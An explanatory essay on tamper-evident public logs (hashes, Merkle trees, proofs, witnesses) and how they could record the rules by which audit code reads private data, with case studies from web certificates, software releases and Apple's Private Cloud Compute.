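# Public append-only logs of audit code and disclosure rules

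## Rules for reading private data, and how a tamper-evident log records them

A public append-only log is a record that anyone can read and its operator can add to, and in which readers can detect whether an earlier entry has been deleted or altered. Such logs were first widely used for the certificates used to authenticate websites, and software companies have since used them for the programs they release. They can also record the rules for reading private data. Some oversight systems run a program over private data and release only the program's answers, so that an inspector can learn how common some kind of misuse is without reading anyone's messages. Privacy then depends on what the program looks for and how much of what it finds may leave the machine. Whoever sets those rules can loosen them without the people whose data is being read noticing, so the proposal is to publish every version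 of the rules in a public append-only log.

### One program in four versions

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often people ask an AI company's model about biological weapons. The company will not hand over its usage records, and its customers would not want it to. The two sides agree that the records will stay sealed on a machine that neither side's staff can browse, the regulator's program will run on that machine, and only a table of counts will come out. Version 1 of the program scores every account from 0 to 1 on how likely it is that the owner has sought help with bioweapons. It flags the accounts that score above 0.9 and prints the number of flagged accounts for each group of users, such as the customers in one town or the staff of one firm. It prints nothing for groups with fewer than 100 accounts.

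Over the next year the regulator issues three more versions.

| Version | What the regulator changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | Counts accounts flagged for bioweapons questions, in groups of at least 100 |
| 2 | Lowers the flagging threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 | More people come under suspicion |
| 3 | Adds a query on political organising | The program looks for something new |
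| 4 | Cuts the minimum group from 100 to 1 | The table can reveal facts about individuals |

The rule-setter, here the regulator, decides which checks run over private data and what they may reveal. The audit code is the program that runs over the records and produces the released answer. Its query set is the list of things it looks for. At first this list holds only the bioweapons question, with its threshold, and version 3 adds the political question. The disclosure rule fixes which answers leave the system, to whom and in how much detail. Version 1 releases only counts, only to the regulator, and only for groups of 100 or more. A scope change is any change that makes the system look for more, look at more people or data, or reveal more. Versions 2, 3 and 4 are scope changes, and each could fit on a single line of code.

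Version 4 does the most damage. In a group of one account, the count is either 0 or 1, so it reveals a yes-or-no fact about one person. Yet the public description, that the program releases only counts, remains true of all four versions. Version 2 is harder to spot because the jump in its bioweapons totals could come from either a lower threshold or a surge in dangerous questions, and a reader who has only the table cannot tell which.

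Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a tool that groups conversations with the company's Claude models by topic, keeps a group only if it exceeds minimum numbers of accounts and conversations. A language model then reads each group's summary and removes the group if the summary contains private information. A full record of Clio's disclosure rule would therefore need the wording of the model's instruction and the model's version, as well as the two minimums. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a stricter design. Its program sorts records into ten clusters, adds random noise to the size of each, and releases a cluster's summary only if the noisy size reaches 50. The designers fixed this threshold before they processed any of the protected records, since someone who had already seen the sizes could choose a threshold that would release a particular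 cluster's summary. An outsider cannot verify that order unless the designers published the threshold beforehand somewhere they could not later change it.

### Hashes, trees and checkpoints

If the regulator only posted each version on its website, it could later replace the page, and a citizen who had saved the old text could not prove that the regulator had published it. A tamper-evident log solves this problem with a few cryptographic components.

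The smallest part is the hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed size. In practice, nobody can find two texts with the same value. SHA-256, the usual choice today, produces 32 bytes. Changing "100" to "1" in the regulator's program produces an entirely different hash. A hash function can become insecure over time, which matters for a record of rules that people may want to consult decades later. Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a step-by-step introduction to such logs, gives the example of SHA-1, an older function that was a reasonable choice in 1995. In 2017, researchers produced two messages with the same SHA-1 hash. Under *RFC 9162*, the current specification for certificate logs, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, a log cannot change its hash function midway. If the function weakens, the operator must freeze the log and start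 another.

A single hash over the whole list of rule versions would already expose any change to the list. To check it, though, a reader would need every entry. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1979, avoids this. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value remains, the root hash. In the specification by Laurie and colleagues the two kinds of hash are

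- for an entry *d*: L = H(0x00 ‖ *d*)
- for a pair: N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

where ‖ means that one string follows another. The leading byte, 0 for an entry and 1 for a pair, keeps anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose the regulator's four versions are the first four entries. L1 is the hash of entry 1, and N(1–2) is the hash over entries 1 and 2, computed from L1 and L2. Likewise, N(3–4) is computed from L3 and L4, and the root, N(1–4), is computed from N(1–2) and N(3–4). If the regulator later edits one character of version 4, L4 changes, which changes N(3–4) and therefore the root.

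The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint, or a "signed tree head" in certificate logs. The specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example with one line for the log's name, one for its size (20,852,163 entries), and one for the root hash, followed by the signatures. The signature prevents the operator from later disowning the root. A citizen who keeps the regulator's checkpoint for size 4 can detect any later rewriting of the four versions without a copy of them. The checkpoint doesn't contain the old wording, so she can recover it only if somebody has kept the text.

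### The two proofs

Say the log has grown to seven entries. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the specification splits the list at the largest power of two below it, which for seven is four. The tree then looks like this, with R7 as the new root:

```
                  R7
               /      \
          N(1–4)        N(5–7)
         /     \        /    \
    N(1–2)   N(3–4)  N(5–6)   L7
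     /  \     /  \    /  \
    L1  L2   L3  L4  L5  L6
```

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. For example, someone who has the text of version 4, which cut the minimum group to 1, and the checkpoint for size 7 can check whether the log contains that version. The operator sends her three hashes: L3, N(1–2) and N(5–7). She hashes the text to get L4, combines it with L3 to get N(3–4), combines that with N(1–2) to get N(1–4), and combines that with N(5–7). If the result equals R7, the entry is in the log, and she has confirmed this without reading the other six entries.

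A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. The proof is simple when a log grows from four entries to seven, because the new tree splits after the fourth entry and the old root is the root of its left half. The citizen's old checkpoint holds that root, N(1–4), and the new checkpoint holds R7. The operator needs to send only one hash, N(5–7), which covers the three new entries. The citizen computes H(0x01 ‖ N(1–4) ‖ N(5–7)) with her saved N(1–4) and compares the result with R7. If the two match, the first four entries are unchanged. A regulator who had quietly restored the "100" in version 4 would have built R7 on a different left half, and the citizen's result could then match R7 only if the regulator had found two different inputs with the same hash.

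Other sizes take a few more hashes, since the old root is not always a single node in the new tree. Growing from three entries to seven takes four hashes, and growing from six to seven takes three. Laurie and colleagues give the upper bound as the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one.

Proofs grow slowly, because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. A million is a little less than 2 to the power of 20, so an inclusion proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof at that size needs at most 21 hashes. A log could reach a million entries if many agencies shared it, or if it recorded every run as well as every rule, and a phone could still check either proof in an instant.

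### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs check a log only against its own earlier states, so they can't detect an operator who keeps two logs. The regulator could show privacy groups a log that stops at version 1 of the rules and show the company another that contains version 4. Each log grows correctly, so every proof passes. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that the auditing methods in their specification fail against it, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

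An operator who shows a reader a false version of the log may have to maintain it for her forever. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out, a reader who insists that every new checkpoint extend her last one can never rejoin the honest log. Two signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots are enough to prove to anyone that the operator lied, but two people have to compare them first. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated prover to work out when certificate logs let people identify the party at fault. They found that the basic system does so only on the assumption that the log is honest. Of the two extensions they examined, having users exchange checkpoints (known as gossip) did not remove this assumption, but having an auditor check the log's signed promises of inclusion against its actual contents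 did. Exchanging checkpoints does not address the case where an operator promises to add an entry and then leaves it out, so anyone who relies on a logged rule should ask for the inclusion proof and not accept a promise.

Gossip among ordinary users has also proved hard to organise. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, give the job to a few independent parties, the witnesses, and their protocol is simple enough to follow in full:

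1. The log operator sends each witness its new checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it has on file.
3. The operator returns a consistency proof between the two.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint and will sign it for readers. If the proof fails, the witness holds evidence that it can pass to an auditor.

A reader accepts a checkpoint only when enough witnesses have signed it. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that if there are 3F + 1 witnesses and at most F of them are dishonest, requiring 2F + 1 signatures prevents readers from accepting conflicting checkpoints. For example, when F is 1, there are four witnesses and a reader requires three signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures in total, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two would be honest,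 and an honest witness signs only checkpoints that extend one another, so it would not sign both. In general, two checkpoints need 2(2F + 1) signatures, which is F + 1 more than the number of witnesses, so at least one honest witness would have to sign both. The guarantee covers only readers who rely on the same set of witnesses. An operator who could give people different lists of witnesses could still show them conflicting checkpoints.

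A log operator that also acts as a witness can show users conflicting histories if too few signatures are required. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a log to a directory where people look up each other's encryption keys. Users' software requires signatures from any two of three witnesses, which belong to a team at Google, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the log. Any two different pairs of these witnesses share only one member. If that member is the operator's own witness, the operator can sign one history alongside Google and a conflicting one alongside Mullvad, and users' software will accept both. Under the formula of Meiklejohn and colleagues, a log with three witnesses, one of whom may cheat, needs all three signatures. The keyserver is a demonstration with low stakes, but a regulator that ran the log of its own rules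 and supplied one of three witnesses would have the same opportunity and more reason to use it.

Stricter quorums make a log less reliable. With 3F + 1 witnesses and 2F + 1 required signatures, the log is guaranteed to keep advancing only if every honest witness is always online, which Meiklejohn and colleagues do not consider realistic. Having many more witnesses helps. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) envisaged more than 3,000, of whom 1,000 could conspire without being able to rewrite the log's history. Far fewer are available today. A public network now lets operators of new logs sign up with volunteer witnesses, but Transparency.dev, a website about such logs, lists Google's witnesses as test and staging machines, with the production witness still in preparation.

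### Who reads the entries

A witness never looks at what an entry contains. Under *tlog cosignature*, its signature means only that, at a stated time, the signed checkpoint was the largest consistent one the witness had seen for that log. Version 4 of the regulator's program would therefore collect the same signatures as version 1. A monitor, either a person or a program, instead reads new entries and looks for unwanted ones. Valsorda says a log without monitoring is as useless as a backup that nobody ever restores.

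Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns monitors against relying on an operator's search page, because an ordinary log can't prove that a search has returned every match. A monitor has to download all the entries, even to find the few that concern it. It also has to check that it has the latest checkpoint, since an operator can hide a recent entry by serving an old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version of the keyserver's monitoring tool lacked that check, and he later said the easiest way to add it was to use the dates in the witnesses' signatures.

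Some log entries are easier for a monitor to judge than others. In the log of software modules for the programming language Go, any computer can check that no version of a module appears with two different hashes. With web certificates, only the owner of a domain knows whether he asked for the certificate. The regulator's rules would range from easy to hard. A ten-line script that compares each minimum group size with the previous one would catch version 4 within minutes. Anyone can read the new query in version 3, but whether a regulator of AI misuse may count political organisers depends on its legal mandate. Version 2 may be the hardest to judge, because an outsider can see the number 0.6 but, without access to the records, has little means of finding out how many harmless biology students score above it.

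Transparency.dev compares a log to the cameras in a shop, which only help to reconstruct a theft if nobody watches the footage as it comes in. Late detection may be even worse for private data, because the shop may recover its goods, but nobody can take back what version 4 has revealed about a person. If the regulator may run a rule as soon as it logs it, even a perfect monitor could detect a bad rule too late to prevent the disclosure. A compulsory wait between logging a rule and running it would give monitors a chance to object first, but the log's mathematics does not provide one.

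The log makes tampering evident, but it does not prevent the regulator from writing version 4, and the operator's software will record a bad rule just as it records a good one. Sources disagree about how much this is worth. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), a general standard for logging signed statements, holds that transparency does not stop dishonest parties but does hold them accountable. Hicks (2023) is more sceptical in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, arguing that publication produces evidence but accountability needs somebody with the power to act on it. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where accountability weakened after a duty to publish datasets replaced formal audits. For rules over private data, the sceptical view seems the better guide, because few outsiders have power over a regulator comparable to that of web browser makers,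 who can stop accepting the certificates of an authority that misbehaves.

Hicks also warns that even when all the cryptography is sound, the party that supplies the entries can control what reaches the log. The regulator could log version 1 of a program and run version 4. Every proof described so far would still succeed, because a hash covers the submitted text, not the program running on the sealed machine.

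### Secret rules and running code

Two problems remain. The logged text may not be the program that runs. The regulator may also have good reason to keep part of the text secret, because people seeking help with bioweapons would avoid any phrase on a published list. Six other tools are relevant to these problems.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden text, so that its author can reveal the text later but cannot alter it. A hash can serve as one. If the regulator logs the hash of its query list today and publishes the list in five years, anyone can then hash the list and compare. A plain hash may not hide a short or predictable text, because readers can guess the text and check their guesses. If the regulator logs the hash of its minimum group size, for example, a reader can hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. Valsorda avoided plain hashes of email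 addresses in the keyserver's log for the same reason. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the string together with the text. Until the reveal, an outsider can see that the regulator has logged a new rule but not what it says, and so cannot tell the addition of the political query from the correction of a spelling mistake.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data, which is enough when readers need only one fact about the hidden text. For example, the regulator could commit to its rules and prove that the hidden minimum group size is at least 100. The company could also prove that the published table came from running the committed program on the committed records. Each proof establishes only the statement its author chose, so the proof about the minimum group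 size would still hold if the program contained the political query.

The sealed machine in the example could be an enclave, a protected area of a computer where the hardware shields memory from the computer's operator. The company owns the server and the regulator supplies the program. If the hardware works as designed, neither can read the records or change the program while it runs. Both must trust the maker of the chip.

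A measurement is a hash of the software loaded in an enclave or a server. Version 4 has a different measurement from version 1, even if they differ by only a couple of characters. The measurement is 32 bytes that mean nothing to a reader, so somebody must connect it to readable source code. A reproducible build does this by compiling the source code in such a way that anyone who repeats the build gets the identical program file. Transparency.dev describes a log for the firmware of the USB Armory, a small security device. Each entry lists the source version, the build tools and the hash of the finished file, so any reader can rebuild the file and compare. A measurement covers only what the hardware hashed. If the program reads its minimum group size from a separate settings file after loading, the regulator can change that size from 100 to 1 without changing the measurement.

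In attestation, the hardware signs a report of the measurement, and a remote user checks the signature and the value. Combined with a log, attestation can ensure that the running rule matches the published one. The company encrypts its records and releases the key only to an enclave whose attested measurement appears in the log, much as devices that use Apple's Private Cloud Compute refuse to send data to unlisted software. The regulator can still write version 4, but it cannot run it on the records without first publishing its measurement.

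Real systems combine these parts in different ways and leave some of them out. A reader can test each combination against the four versions of the regulator's program by asking whether an outsider with only the public log could have noticed the lower threshold, the political query and the group of one, and whether she would have noticed before the program ran, soon afterwards, or years later. Even a log that passes on all counts begins with version 1, so it doesn't include why the regulator chose 100 rather than 1,000, which queries it considered and dropped, or who objected.

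## Web certificates: what public logging caught and what went unread

Public logs of web certificates have run since 2013, long enough to show how outsiders use a log. A web certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key. A browser uses it to confirm that it has reached the real site before sending a password. Certificate authorities issue these files, and are supposed to check first that whoever asks for one controls the domain. The authority signs the site's certificate, and a "root" authority vouches for that authority. As Hurst explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), the browser follows this chain until it reaches a root certificate that came with the browser.

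Browsers trust several hundred certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. Even if a bank chooses a careful authority, an impostor may still get a certificate in the bank's name from a careless one.

### The DigiNotar break-in

In the summer of 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue certificates for other people's sites. On 28 August, somebody used one of these certificates, for google.com, to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article by one of the Google engineers behind the logs, describes the aftermath. DigiNotar had known of the breach since at least 19 July. A later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. Revoking DigiNotar's roots two weeks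 after the discovery also disabled a root that the Dutch government used, so people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear goods electronically through customs. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

Google had no public list it could check for false google.com certificates. Browser makers relied on outside auditors, who tended to examine an authority's working practices and track record more than its technical correctness, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website. One of several remedies Laurie considered was pinning, in which a site tells browsers in advance which certificates to accept. But a site that loses its key then stops working until the pin expires, and a pin that expires quickly gives little protection. Google chose to let authorities keep issuing certificates as before, but to make them do it in public. More than 2.5 billion certificates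 have been logged since 2013, according to the project's website.

### The path of one certificate

Suppose a bookshop wants a certificate for its website. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a critical account from 2023, explains how the system works in practice:

1. The bookshop asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the shop controls the domain.
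2. The authority writes a draft, known as a pre-certificate, and submits it to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to add the entry. Chrome gives logs at most 24 hours to do so.
4. The authority copies the promises into the finished certificate and sends it to the shop.
5. A customer's browser checks the chain of signatures and looks for the promises. Chrome wants them from two logs it accepts, or from three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. If any are missing, it refuses to connect.
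6. The shop, or a monitoring service acting for it, searches the logs for certificates in the shop's name and complains about any that the shop didn't request.

Logging is compulsory because the browser rejects unlogged certificates. Authorities had little reason to take part voluntarily. Logging meant extra work and mostly made their own mistakes easier to see. It didn't make their customers safer, since an attacker could always try another authority. Google got authorities to take part by planning to have Chrome reject unlogged certificates. This was risky because people would abandon a browser that failed on too many sites, so Google started with a premium class of certificates, with the requirement scheduled for January 2015. By then, authorities that issued over 94% of certificates had agreed to include the promises in that class.

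Browser makers still have this power. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. Hurst estimates that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web depends on such a key. The authorities have three months to arrange replacements, and Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site that misses the deadline.

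Browsers check that a log has promised to publish a certificate, but not that it has done so. Asking the log for an inclusion proof would reveal which site the user was visiting, and according to Educated Guesswork, no major browser was known to check such proofs by default. A dishonest authority working with two dishonest logs could therefore use a certificate that never appears in public. Chrome runs a limited version of the audit that Treitz and Künnemann found effective. It takes a small sample of connections and checks whether Google has seen their certificates. This can catch cheating only after the browser has accepted the certificate, and the public has to trust Google to run the check.

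Despite these gaps, the logs have helped expose serious incidents, and in several cases the certificate authority lost its trusted status. Many of the problems were simple mistakes that nobody was trying to hide.

Outsiders can also find other people's bad certificates. Ferry and Valadon (2026) started with 945,560 leaked private keys, many from code-sharing sites. Anyone who has a site's private key can impersonate the site. They compared the keys with Google's historical record of logged certificates and linked 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates, of which 2,622 were still valid. They found only 80 revocations. The logs did not mark these certificates as dangerous, but Ferry and Valadon could identify them because they had their own list of compromised keys.

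### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, runs a free service at the numeric address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to turn domain names into computer addresses. Someone who could impersonate the service would learn which sites its users look up and could send them to the wrong ones. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to public logs, but the first public alarm was a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued.

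Even an outsider could see that the entries were odd. They listed domain names such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered, and at least one named a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina seems to have noticed some of the problems itself. According to the dates in Cloudflare's timeline, it revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes and four more after 19 to 42 days, all before the public alarm. But it kept issuing new ones, and three were still valid when the alarm came. Cloudflare learned about the certificates from people outside the company.

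Few companies were better placed to notice. Cloudflare runs certificate logs of its own, as well as a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. It admits to three failures:

- The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- Even if it had, Cloudflare had not set up enough filtering, and it had too many names and new certificates for staff to review by hand.
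- Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

Early on 2 September somebody reported the certificates through Cloudflare's channel for security flaws, but the people sorting the reports misjudged that report and a second one the next morning. A message to a public mailing list about certificate logs, at 10:59 on 3 September, reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. By 21:27 Microsoft had said it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last of them the following morning. The first effective response therefore came about ten and a half hours after the mailing list message. The misjudged reports had delayed it by a little over a day, after the log entries had gone unread for a year and a half.

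Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

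Cloudflare was also lucky that the certificates were in the logs at all. Browsers require a log's promise to publish the certificate, but most programs that look up addresses don't. Fina could have left all twelve certificates out of the logs, and any such program that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. Fina's explanation makes publication sound like part of the mistake. It wrote that staff made an error when entering the addresses for an internal test, "and as such they were published on Certificate Transparency log servers". Cloudflare answered that publishing test certificates is fine, and that the error was using live keys to sign certificates for an address that belonged to someone else.

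### Making the log entry the certificate

The system is now changing, largely because of quantum computers. Signatures that could withstand a quantum computer are much longer than today's. One leading scheme uses 2,420 bytes per signature, while current signatures can take as little as 64. A certificate with two log promises needs three signatures, which would total 7,260 bytes under that scheme, and a site sends them at the start of each new connection. In the draft internet standard *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose saving most of that space by merging the certificate with its log entry.

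Today an authority vouches for a site by signing a certificate, which it submits to a log run by someone else. Under the draft, the authority keeps its own log of everything it issues and vouches for a site by adding an entry. It signs a checkpoint and sends the new entries to outside parties called cosigners. Like witnesses, cosigners check that the log has only grown. Some of them, called mirrors, also keep a full copy. The site's certificate consists of the site's details, an inclusion proof and the cosigners' signatures. A browser that already has a recent root hash doesn't need the signatures.

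Let's Encrypt, an authority that aims to be ready to issue such certificates in 2027, points out that they cannot exist outside the tree. The browser therefore no longer has to rely on a log's promise to add an entry later. It must still refuse certificates that lack the right signatures, since an authority could otherwise build a tree and show it to nobody. Google's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires a mirror's signature on full-length certificates even during testing.

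Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates of this type for early 2027 and allows more authorities to join from the third quarter. Most other major browsers have since announced support. Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reports that Cloudflare intends to become an authority and start issuing these certificates in the first quarter of 2027.

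None of this would have forced Fina to log its twelve certificates, because a program that accepts unlogged certificates of the old type can keep accepting them. An authority can also still issue a certificate it shouldn't. Benjamin and colleagues aim only to ensure that browsers reject such a certificate or that monitors can see it.

Under the new design, each new entry will be in exactly one log, so monitors will no longer download the same certificate from several logs, as they often do now. But they'll have many more entries to read. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects the new certificates to last at most seven days and sites to replace them after about four, so a site that once needed one certificate a year would need about 90. For a company like Cloudflare, which already had more alerts than it could handle, only better filtering will help.

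Monitors may also have less time to check entries. The draft lets an authority stop serving entries a set time after they expire, and gives six months as an example. If Fina's twelve certificates had each lasted seven days under that policy, the first six could have disappeared from its log before anyone reported them. That may be acceptable for certificates, which are harmless once they expire. A log of rules for reading private data should keep its entries for much longer, since people may have reason to ask years later what a program was looking for when it read their messages.

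### Who would read a log of rules?

Certificate logs rely on domain owners to check entries against their own records. Owners have a strong motive to do this, because an impostor could rob their customers. The new design relies on owners even more, because its entries contain only a hash of the site's key. Owners can check that hash against the keys they know, but researchers studying weak keys have to collect the keys elsewhere.

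The query on political organising in version 3 of the regulator's program has no such owner. The people it counts may not know that it counts them, and each of them loses too little from being counted in a total to spend time reading audit code. Even if one of them did read it, she couldn't use her own records to show whether the query was wrong. The regulator would say that organised groups are a plausible source of bioweapons risk, and a civil liberties group would say that the query has nothing to do with bioweapons. An owner's word is more or less enough to establish that a certificate is false, but there is no agreed list of wrong entries that could settle a dispute over this query.

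Outsiders could write partial lists, much as Ferry and Valadon used a list of leaked keys. A list might include any query that mentions politics, religion or trade unions. A script could check new rules against it, but would catch version 3 only if the regulator described the query honestly. A query for "coordinated activity across accounts" might count the same people without using any of the listed words. Cloudflare's first failure was similar, in that its monitor handled domain names well but missed a certificate for an IP address.

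A log of rules does have the large advantage of being short. The regulator in the example published four versions in a year, and one person could read them all in an afternoon. Cloudflare's other two failures came from having too many alerts, and a log this short would produce hardly any. A regulator could also wait before putting a new version into use. Laurie mentions a slower design for certificates, in which the log would prove that monitors had seen a new entry and had time to object before anyone could use it. The certificate authorities would not accept a delay of even hours, but for a regulator that changes its rules three times a year, a month's delay would be a minor nuisance. Still, a delay helps only if somebody reads the entry in the meantime, and Fina's first certificate would have got through a waiting period of a year and a half.

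The regulator also has no more reason to log its rules than the certificate authorities had to log their certificates, so somebody has to reject unlogged programs, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. In the example, the company could do this by withholding the key to its records from any program that isn't in the log. That works as long as the records can be read only through the sealed machine. If the regulator can also demand a copy of the records under some other legal power, it can run an unlogged program on the copy, just as Fina's certificates worked with most address-lookup programs without being logged.

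The obvious remedy for unread entries is to appoint someone to read them. A privacy commissioner, for example, could be legally required to examine every new rule and publish an opinion before the regulator runs it. The commissioner should probably also have to answer reports from the public, since in Fina's case the strangers who found the certificates had to try three times before the right team at Cloudflare responded. An appointed reader would still lack a domain owner's certainty about what is wrong, and could lose interest, whereas a bank protecting its own customers probably would not.

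Log entries would be easier to check if they contained more evidence. Google is exploring a system in which certificate authorities publish their proof that the applicant controlled the domain, so that anyone could check a certificate without asking the domain's owner. The regulator could likewise publish, with each version of its program, the legal provision it relies on and the name of the official who approved the change. Outsiders could then spot a rule that nobody had approved, but they still couldn't determine whether an approved rule fell within the regulator's mandate.

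## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: devices that refuse unlisted software

Browsers reject certificates that no log has promised to publish, and some software companies now apply a similar rule to programs. iPhones send AI tasks that are too demanding for the phone to Apple's servers, through a service called Private Cloud Compute. The phone encrypts each request only to a server that can prove it runs software from a public log. The company in the regulator example could protect its records in the same way.

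### Logging program files

Binary transparency means recording program files in a tamper-evident log. Software makers have long signed their files, and a computer checks the signature before it installs an update. But a thief with the signing key, or a dishonest employee, can sign a doctored version and send it to a single victim, whose computer will accept it. If computers also require a log entry, the attacker has to record the doctored file publicly, as Transparency.dev points out.

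Go's checksum database is a simple example. Go programmers build on modules written by strangers. When a programmer first downloads a module, her computer saves its hash and compares later downloads with it, but this doesn't help if the first download was bad. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits to monitoring such logs, explains that Go therefore logs the hashes of all modules, so that her computer can check even the first download. Someone who takes over a module can still release a malicious version, but can't hide it from the module's real author, who can watch the log for entries under the module's name.

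Google has launched two logs for Android software. According to Google's *Binary Transparency*, they help a user trace a file on her phone back to its source code, where the source is available, and confirm that nobody, including people who might have the signing keys, has altered it.

### The hidden version attack

An attacker can follow all the rules of such a log and still distribute a bad program with almost no one noticing. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) studies Debian, a free operating system whose users download programs from a central archive. In what the paper calls a hidden version attack, the archive may conspire with a maintainer, one of the people who prepare programs for it. They make version 1.2.1 of a program, which contains a backdoor, and a harmless version 1.3.0, and they sign and log both correctly. The archive offers 1.2.1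 only to the victim and then immediately offers 1.3.0 to everyone, so other users go straight to 1.3.0. The log still lists 1.2.1, but the maintainer, who is the person most likely to notice an unexpected release, is part of the attack.

The regulator could do this with its rules. At midnight it could log version 4, which cuts the minimum group to one account, run it once, and an hour later log a version 5 that restores the minimum of 100. Anyone who looked up the current rule the next morning would find nothing wrong. Hof and Carle suggest a minimum time between releases, or a fixed timetable, so that a release at the wrong time sets off an alarm. If the regulator had to leave each version in force for at least a month, people would have time to find a bad rule, but not before version 4 had produced its table on the first night.

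After an alarm, somebody has to work out what the suspect version does. Reading the source code won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker added only to the binary, the file that a compiler produces from the source and that the computer runs. Recompiling the source and comparing the two binaries is often inconclusive too, because compilers may include details such as the date or a folder name, which can make two untampered builds differ.

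A reproducible build removes those differences. In Hof and Carle's design, the log holds the source code itself, and monitors rebuild every package that changes. If the result differs from the binary the archive distributed, the archive is to blame, and anyone can prove it by repeating the build. If the two match, any backdoor must be in the source, where investigators can look for it, and the signature on the source identifies the maintainer. Hof and Carle replayed more than 3,000 Debian updates from two years through their system and found many bugs.

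### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple's servers have to decrypt a request before their AI model can work on it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are still too slow for large models, so Apple can't offer the protection of its messaging service, which carries texts that the company is unable to read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, makes three promises instead. A server uses the data only to fulfil the request, it deletes the data once it has answered, and Apple's own staff can't see the data at any point. The log is there to let outsiders check these promises:

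1. Apple finishes a production build of the server software and enters its measurement in an append-only log.
2. A phone with a request asks for servers, and Apple's load balancer offers a small group of them without knowing who the user is.
3. Each server supplies an attestation of the software it is running.
4. The phone compares the measurements with the log, and encrypts its request so that only servers with a logged release can read it.
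5. The request travels through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
6. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.
7. Apple publishes the software image, the full set of program files behind the measurement, within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner.

Apple can run an unlogged program on one of its servers, but no phone will send that server a request it can read. The relay and a load balancer that can't identify the user also make a hidden version attack harder, because an attacker who compromised one server would struggle to route a chosen person's requests to it. The attacker would have to compromise many servers to be reasonably sure of receiving that person's requests.

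The servers also have a disclosure rule, which is that only types of record Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. They have no general-purpose logging. Apple has released the source code of the program that filters these records, so outsiders can read the rule, much as they could read the regulator's minimum group size.

All of this depends on the attestation being accurate. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary on the announcement, praised the design but noted that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the system can guarantee to users. A dishonest Apple could in principle vouch for a server running unlisted software. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, under an arrangement that partly addresses this objection. For any component there that could leak user data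 if compromised, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat both. Apple was still phasing in the full protections there during a preview that summer.

### What outsiders have found

Apple gives researchers unusual access to its server software. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced a test environment that runs the software on an ordinary Mac with minor changes. They can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the program files, and alter them to see what happens. Apple pays up to $50,000 for a mistake in the servers' configuration that exposes data, up to $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation doesn't cover, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes over a server.

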